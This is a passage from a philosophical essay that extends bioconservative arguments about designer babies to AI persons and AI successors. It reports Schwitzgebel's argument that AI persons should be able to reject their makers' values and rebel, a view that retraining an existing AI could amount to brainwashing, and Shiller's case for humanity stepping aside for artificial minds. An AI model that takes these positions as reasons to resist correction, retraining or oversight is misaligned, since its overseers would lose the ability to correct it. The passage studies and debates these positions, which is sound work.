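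Earlier generations could have claimed with equal confidence that they already lived long enough. Bailey recalls a world in which half of all children died before their first birthday, and a comfortable writer of that time might well have declared its medicine sufficient. A Slate review, summarised in The Kurzweil Library's *My Son, the Robot* (2003), criticised McKibben for assuming that we stand at a turning point in history. His best answer is that germline engineering differs in kind from earlier medicine, because it would change what people are, whereas antibiotics changed what happened to them. This gives him a reason to stop now and not in 1850, but the reason comes entirely from his arguments about meaning and choice, not from the claim that we already live long enough, which earlier generations would have been wrong to make.

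McKibben accepts gene therapy for patients and embryo screening for disease, but he rejects germline engineering altogether, even to prevent disease, because he sees no obvious line between repair and improvement. Salon's *Faster! Stronger! Less human!* objects that societies draw such lines all the time, for example when they treat abortion at eight months differently from abortion at three months.

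McKibben's line between screening and engineering has since become harder to defend. In Scientific American's *Environmental Thinker Bill McKibben Sounds Warning on Technology* (2019), he said that screening "doesn't let you improve your child". Parents who screen for height and IQ are now trying to do that. Screening installs nothing in the child, so his argument about installed ability does not apply to these parents, but his argument about competition does.

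### Machines that would leave us behind

In *Design-a-kid* McKibben describes futurists who expect our descendants to leave for "the stars or the computer banks" while *Homo sapiens* stays behind. He says they can discuss this casually because they see nothing particularly significant about human beings as they are. In *Enough* he quotes Rodney Brooks of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, who says that people, their children and their dogs are machines (p. 204). McKibben thinks anyone who believes this can stop worrying about the loss of human meaning, because on that view human life never had any.

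This fits some of his targets better than others. At the 1999 conference he describes, Bostrom predicted "love that is stronger, purer and more secure" than any human being has known. Someone who hopes for that values love, and may think highly of human beings while expecting their successors to be even better.

McKibben writes that consciousness "doesn't make us better than robots", only different. The Nation's reviewer asked him whether he had considered re-engineering the species to cure its cruelty. McKibben conceded that one could call human beings a huge problem and argue that "we'd be better off with something else in their place", but said that for him we remain a "sweet, interesting, intriguing species" with potential we have not yet realised. This reply expresses an attachment to humanity and would not persuade anyone who doesn't share it, but it means he does not have to show that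 no machine could ever surpass us.

He also doubts that the machine future would be worth having. In her New York Review of Books review of *Enough*, the novelist Margaret Atwood reports his reaction to the idea of immortal minds pondering why there is something rather than nothing: "for this we trade our humanity?" He later described the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who took about 110 pills a day in the hope of surviving until he could download his mind. In *Why climate activist Bill McKibben is concerned about AI and genetic engineering* (Heim 2019), McKibben says that people who never died would not be human in the sense we have known. Bailey calls immortality a "self-correcting problem", since anyone who found endless life empty could end it. This answers the complaint that immortality would be boring, but not the claim that immortals would no longer be human, which McKibben asserts more than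 he argues.

### Can a society refuse a technology?

Futurists often add that all this will happen anyway. McKibben replies that people, unlike beavers, can decide not to build a dam, and he gives historical examples. Ming China burned the fleet that Admiral Zheng He had sailed as far as Africa in the early fifteenth century, and made it a capital offence to build a ship with more than two masts. Tokugawa Japan turned away from firearms for two centuries. The Amish examine each new technology and decide whether to accept it.

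Bailey easily answers the first two examples. China's emperors made the decision, not the "great people" McKibben credits with it, and the samurai had an obvious interest in suppressing a weapon that any peasant could use. Japan's rulers also restricted guns more than they abolished them, and they rearmed in a hurry after American warships arrived in 1853.

The Amish do choose for themselves, but Bailey thinks they prove the opposite of what McKibben wants them to, because they abstain without stopping anyone else. McKibben's argument about competition is the best reply. Amish families can do without cars because their children are not competing with the neighbours' children for the same places at university. Parents who want those places could not opt out of an intelligence race so easily.

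*Design-a-kid* gives better examples, which involve actual dams. The conservationist David Brower helped keep one out of the Grand Canyon, and in 1999 the US government blew up the working Edwards Dam in Maine so that fish could pass. Those were open political decisions in a rich democracy. But a clinic or a laboratory can move to another country in response to such a decision, which the Grand Canyon dam could not have done.

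Bailey's last objection is that a ban also removes choices, and that McKibben is "awfully eager" to limit them for a man who says he favours freedom. The geneticist Eric Lander, a leader of the Human Genome Project, suggested the best reply at an MIT conference that The Nation describes. He wanted an absolute ban on germline therapy for the time being, so that society would one day have to repeal it deliberately. Such a ban delays the choice without abolishing it, but the delay may harm people who fall ill in the meantime, and that harm may be as irreversible as any edit.

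### From designer babies to chatbots

In 2003, a reviewer for Enter Stage Right thought robots were too far off to worry about. McKibben returned to them in *Falter* (2019), where he treated artificial intelligence and genetic engineering, along with climate change, as threats to the human future. He told The Intercept that he worried less about runaway machines than about the assault on meaning and purpose. Even if AI "works as it's supposed to", he told Scientific American, it would supplant human beings "as the measure of meaning in the world".

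McKibben wrote *Regular Old Intelligence is Sufficient* in 2023, as chatbots spread. In it he backed the call for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 and repeated that humans are "good enough". Some people pointed to faster drug discovery. He answered that some patients might die without a drug, but that avoiding extinction mattered more and there was no hurry. He still considered restraint the special human gift, shared by no other creature "and perhaps by no machine". He now cited nuclear weapons, biological weapons and designer babies as proof that restraint works, although He Jiankui's gene-edited children had already been born.

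His politics have changed more than his philosophy. The Nation had complained that *Enough* blamed no particular economic structure. By September 2026, in *The Two Horsemen, Riding in Formation*, McKibben (2026) was attacking the "oligarchs" behind AI and the gas their data centres burn. When the industry's leaders backed a slowdown, he gave local resistance to those data centres much of the credit. He also gives extinction a higher priority than he used to. In October, in *A human environmentalism*, McKibben (2026) wrote that anything which realistically threatens billions of deaths "should be unconscionable", and only then turned to meaning.

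McKibben's argument from meaning has changed since 2003, when he feared that parents would install an ability in a child and so spoil her achievement. His examples in 2026 are *New Yorker* cartoonists, whose style AI systems imitate down to the signature, and mathematicians, who protested in a joint letter that AI was producing results without the understanding that years of training used to bring. Nobody has altered these people, but they may find that a machine has done the work first, and McKibben objects that "the point is the doing".

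He had already used the marathon to make this case in 2023, arguing that if the aim were only to cover the distance quickly, "you could just drive a car". Cars have not stopped people from running marathons, so the comparison also suggests that people can keep doing things that machines do better. But few runners depend on marathons for a living, whereas the cartoonists he knew earned theirs with their wit.

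## Whether the arguments apply to AI successors

McKibben took thinking machines seriously from the start, but Habermas was scornful about them. In *The Future of Human Nature*, Habermas dismisses "adolescent speculations" about the superior intelligence of future robots and complains of engineers "intoxicated by science fiction" (p. 15). Later he describes writers who expect chip implants to improve human beings, or expect to see them "ousted by intelligent robots" (p. 41), and leaves open whether these are serious predictions or the products of a feverish imagination (p. 42). Either way, he thinks they show how people could come to regard human nature as material for engineering and stop seeing themselves as persons who decide how to live and answer for what they do. He adds that genetic engineering does not yet go that far.

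So he already saw replacement by machines as a further step in the same direction as designer babies. Applying his premises and Sandel's to AI still means going beyond their examples, and the result depends on whether each premise is about the designed being, the designer, or the humans left behind.

### What could an artificial mind complain of?

Clara's complaint about authorship depends on her claim that she would have been the same person without the edit to her genes. An AI that developers build from nothing can't make that claim, because with different abilities and aims it would have been a different AI.

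Habermas's closest case to AI is the Golem, the artificial man of Jewish legend. Such a creature, designed "from the ground up" (p. 89), could not object to its own design, though other people could. He meant this as an extreme case of genetic design, but it fits an AI better than it would fit any human. He doesn't explain very well what other people would be objecting to if the creature has lost nothing.

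The non-identity problem arises when a choice determines who will exist as well as how well they will live. Anyone who owes their existence to such a choice and has a life worth living cannot say that a different choice would have been better for them. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) considers an AI person whose only desire is to serve human beings and who always enjoys doing so. If its makers had decided against building a servant, they would have built a different AI or none, so it seems that they have not harmed this one.

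Bales holds that an act can be wrong without leaving anyone worse off. For example, a husband wrongs his wife if, while she is in the restroom, he changes her restaurant order because he thinks she should eat something healthier, even if she ends up no worse off. Bales also borrows a case from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, in which a couple conceive a child to sell it into slavery. The child may prefer this life to no life, but the couple have still acted wrongly. On the account Bales favours, people can wrong someone by creating them without one of the central goods of a flourishing life, such as autonomy.

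This allows a designed being to have a complaint even if design has not made it worse off. But the complaint in Kavka's case is about slavery. Bales doubts that design alone impairs anyone's autonomy, and says he would not think himself less autonomous if a god had designed him. He suspects that a designed being can be autonomous if its designers choose goals for its own flourishing and leave it plenty of freedom to pursue them.

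The philosopher Maciej Musiał thinks design itself is the problem. He was answering Petersen's *The ethics of robot servitude*, which defends making robots that want to serve. John Danaher sets out their dispute in *The Ethics of Designing People* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2019). Petersen argues that evolution has programmed human beings too, and that parents also have plans for their children. Musiał replies with Habermas's contrast between upbringing and design. Danaher is not persuaded. He thinks a desire that came from an untraceable mix of evolution and upbringing is no more my own than one given to me by a person I could name.

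He concedes that it might be wrong to create a person who longs to do the ironing, but suggests that such a person could choose to be reprogrammed. This isn't much help, because a robot that longs to iron has no reason to want reprogramming. His other suggestion is better. If the designers aim to create someone more capable of deciding how to live, and leave the decision to that person, most of the worry disappears.

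The complaint on behalf of the designed being applies much more to obedient AI persons than to successors, since an AI that takes humanity's place is presumably not serving anyone. In *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) calls an AI safe if people can rely on it not to act against human interests, and aligned if its goals match human goals. He argues that a person with proper self-respect must be able to reject its makers' values and rebel if they oppress it, so nobody should make an AI person safe and aligned. He agrees that a superintelligent AI with other goals might cause human extinction, and he would allow safe and aligned AI persons if nothing else could save humanity. Otherwise, he would avoid the problem by not creating AI persons, and anyone who wants neither AI slaves nor AI successors has a strong reason to agree.

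### Trained minds and lost symmetry

Habermas distinguishes between the grown and the made. An AI seems clearly made, but the way developers train current systems complicates this. Habermas quotes the philosopher Hans Jonas, who calls biotechnology "intervention, not building" (p. 47) because it works on a living system that is itself active.

Developing a large language model is partly like growing something and partly like making it. The developers choose the network's structure, the training material and the measure of success, and then a program adjusts billions of numbers that started out random. The model develops like a grown thing, in that nobody writes its abilities one by one and the developers discover some of them only by testing. Its purpose is more like that of a made thing, because a half-trained network has no healthy state apart from the goals its developers set, whereas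 a vine has its own way of being healthy, which a farmer must respect.

Habermas treats the unforeseeable mixing of two parents' chromosomes as a "necessary presupposition" of being oneself (p. 13). If he needed only an outcome that nobody controlled, the random numbers used at the start of an AI's training might be enough, though it would be odd if random numbers could make anyone free. The AI would still lack a body that existed before anyone made plans for it. We don't know whether a mind that never had such a body would miss it.

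Training may also continue after the AI already exists as an individual. Bales notes that machine learning could amount to brainwashing if it changes desires that an AI already has. In that case, the same individual might exist before and after the change, so Clara's complaint would apply to the retraining even if it did not apply to the AI's creation.

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, care less about how a mind starts than about what it can do afterwards. They imagine Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft whose first act on waking is to dive joyfully into the Sun on a three-day scientific mission. Second Probe makes the same dive for the same reasons, but only after being raised by robot parents, attending robot school and spending years comparing other ways to live. They think Second Probe owns its choice more fully. They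 therefore argue that designers should give any AI that can reflect on its values as human beings do a real opportunity to explore others, and they call the ability without that opportunity "a teasing half-gift".

An AI free to revise its values would have what Habermas valued in upbringing, the chance to answer back, even though someone chose its starting point. It would have little reason to object to having been designed. But its makers could not know what it would end up wanting, and Schwitzgebel and Garza admit that it could be far more dangerous to human beings than an AI with fixed values.

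The asymmetry Habermas describes between maker and made may reverse with AI. Clara can't undo her parents' decision or change places with them. An AI that could rewrite itself would not be stuck with its makers' decision in the same way, and if it surpassed them, they might come to depend on it irreversibly. Jonas feared that genetic engineering would lead to "the future bondage of the living to the dead" (p. 48), but with AI the living makers could be in bondage to what they had made.

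Habermas's demand that nobody depend irreversibly on another person would also count against AIs that rule over people, though here it would protect the humans rather than the designed beings. It loses its force once no humans remain. Philosophical Disquisitions makes a parallel point about religion: if God designed everyone, everyone has equal standing. A world inhabited only by designed AIs could be just as equal. The demand for symmetry therefore hardly counts at all against AIs that have replaced people, which many would think a worse outcome than being ruled by them.

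### Mastery and letting go

Sandel's description of hyperagency fits the developers of AI persons at least as well as it fits parents. Parents who edit an embryo change a few of the child's traits, and nobody chooses the rest. The developers of an AI person would try to choose whether it is curious, what it enjoys and whether it minds being switched off.

Engineers are supposed to design things, however, and Sandel's call for openness to the unbidden does not apply to a bridge. His objection becomes serious only if the AI is a person. Even then, his later defence of giftedness relied on goods that exist in established practices such as family life, and there is no established practice of raising artificial minds that design could damage. In a related objection that Schwitzgebel mentions, the philosopher Bartek Chomanski argues that people who create servile beings show the vice of manipulativeness.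 Like Sandel's argument, this objection is about the designer's character, so it is open to Kamm's reply that a bad attitude does not by itself make an act impermissible.

If the AI is a person, openness to the unbidden also applies to how developers shape its values. A parent who is open in this way doesn't insist that her daughter share her values. By the same standard, developers who make sure that an AI person wants only what they chose are hyperparents. Schwitzgebel also compares developers to parents, saying that authoritarian parents try to rule out rebellion while wiser ones hope their children will see past their limitations. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, add that human beings would probably owe such AIs more for having brought them into existence. Taken far enough, this becomes a case for succession, in which humanity accepts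 heirs with strange values much as a farming family accepts a son who wants to be a dancer.

Sandel's "openness to the unbidden" is about how parents should receive a child they have already decided to have, and it gives nobody a duty to create one. Sandel also doesn't ask parents to accept everything a child does, and teaching a child not to hurt people would hardly count as hyperparenting. Hauskeller adds a distinction between what is given and what is a gift. Malaria is given but is not a gift, and the same would be true of an AI that wiped out its makers.

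Musiał suggests that the only ethical way to create an artificial person may be to specify none of its features. Danaher rejects this because designers can choose some features without assigning the person a purpose. He seems right, since parents who left everything about a child's character to chance would be negligent rather than humble. Sandel's premise therefore gives developers a reason to hesitate before creating an artificial person. Once the person exists, the premise is a reason to loosen the developers' control, so it no longer supports opposing succession.

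### The case for stepping aside

The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that once people can create artificial minds with significantly better lives than their own, and can do so with fewer resources, they should arrange for humanity to die out. Shiller assumes that people will be able to give these minds consciousness, love, creativity and whatever else matters morally, without the cruelty and ageing that evolution left in humans.

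Shiller's main argument starts from the common view that it is wrong to enrich ourselves by ruining the climate for people in the distant future. A different climate policy would lead to different people being born, so it would not have made most of the victims better off. Our reasons for protecting the climate must therefore concern how well future beings live, whoever they turn out to be. Shiller sees no good way to hold that such reasons forbid making the future much worse for a small gain but do not also call for making it much better at a small sacrifice. Since land, energy and effort are limited, future human beings would use up what could support artificial minds with better lives.

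Shiller's replacement plan involves no killing or force. Each human generation could be smaller than the last, and people would remain free to have children. Shiller calls replacement "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species", but stops short of calling it an obligation. He would also allow a token number of humans to remain in small communities for the sake of diversity.

Shiller considers whether it would be better to perfect human beings instead. He answers that evolution did not make our bodies easy to repair, and that even perfected human beings would need farmland and space. If some imperfections make life deeper, he adds, designers could give artificial minds "just the perfect amount of imperfection". Such complete control over our successors is a very clear case of what Sandel calls hyperagency, yet Shiller ends by asking humanity to be humble about itself and have "the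 grace to step out of the way".

The non-identity problem does not settle the matter for either side, because neither an AI that nobody builds nor a human child whom nobody conceives has lost anything. Much therefore depends on Shiller's condition that replacement must impose comparatively small losses on people already alive. The bioconservative arguments are strongest here, because they describe losses that he may have left out.

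One such harm is a loss of meaning. McKibben thinks that AI already takes something from mathematicians and cartoonists by doing their work first. If humans were going extinct, people would also know that no human would carry on their work. Shiller sees no reason why the last generation must despair, since they would have the company of each other and of their artificial progeny. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that such beings could even make human lives more meaningful by providing a "collective afterlife", the continuation of human-like lives after ours. A scientist who looks for a cure she won't live to see already relies on something like this. But AI successors would have no use for her cure, while enhanced descendants might, and could also remember her as their great-grandmother. So replacing humans would probably take more meaning from people's lives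 than altering their descendants would, unless the AIs took up enough of what people now care about.

AI successors would also weaken solidarity more than enhanced people would, as long as human beings still exist alongside them. Enhanced people would still have bodies that can fail, so they would have a selfish reason to join Sandel's insurance pool. An AI that never falls ill has no such reason. It could recognise that its talents were not its own doing and decide to help, but human beings would then depend on its goodwill.

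Whether AI successors could continue Habermas's moral community depends largely on whether they are conscious. He describes its members as "subjects capable of speech and action" (p. 10), which does not obviously exclude AIs. If artificial persons gave each other reasons and held each other responsible, a morality of equal respect could outlast humanity. But he also warns that visions of intelligent machines separate "the productivity of the human mind from live subjectivity" (p. 41). Machines that worked brilliantly but experienced nothing would leave a world with no moral community. Shiller assumes that artificial minds can be conscious, though he calls it very reasonable to doubt whether we could ever know this.

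These arguments are difficult to use together because complaints on behalf of designed AIs assume that the AIs are persons, while the losses from replacement are greatest if they are not. Schwitzgebel thinks even a century is an optimistic estimate for settling which systems have the moral standing of persons. He and Garza recommend that developers avoid creating AIs whose standing is unclear. Their advice suits both people who worry about wronging artificial persons and people who fear handing the future to machines that feel nothing.

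Shiller suspects that people reject his conclusion out of a bias like sexism or racism. He is right that being made of silicon would be a poor reason to discount an artificial person's suffering. But equal standing would not oblige human beings to make room for AIs, and a couple who want grandchildren more than happier strangers are not obviously bigots. McKibben's fondness for human beings is evidence of what people would lose, though it doesn't show which beings have better lives. Shiller's principle applies only if that loss is comparatively small.

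The table compares the main premises. McKibben wrote about machines himself, but the AI entries for the other authors extend their premises beyond the cases they developed.

| Premise | Enhanced descendants | AI successors |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship (Habermas) | Applies to edited embryos better than to selected ones | Weak, unless the makers create servants or retrain an existing mind |
| Symmetry (Habermas) | The child can never change places with the designer | Protects any human beings who remain, but has little force once none do |
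| Hyperagency (Sandel) | Applies more strongly the more parents try to control | Applies strongly if the AIs are persons, but also favours giving them freedom |
| Solidarity (Sandel) | At risk if people come to see talent as an achievement | At greater risk while human beings remain, because AIs don't share their bodily risks |
| Meaning (McKibben) | Strongest against engineered motives | Strong for the people left behind, less so if AIs continue human projects |
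| Moral community (Habermas) | At risk if designed people stop seeing themselves as responsible equals | Could survive among artificial persons, but not among machines without experience |
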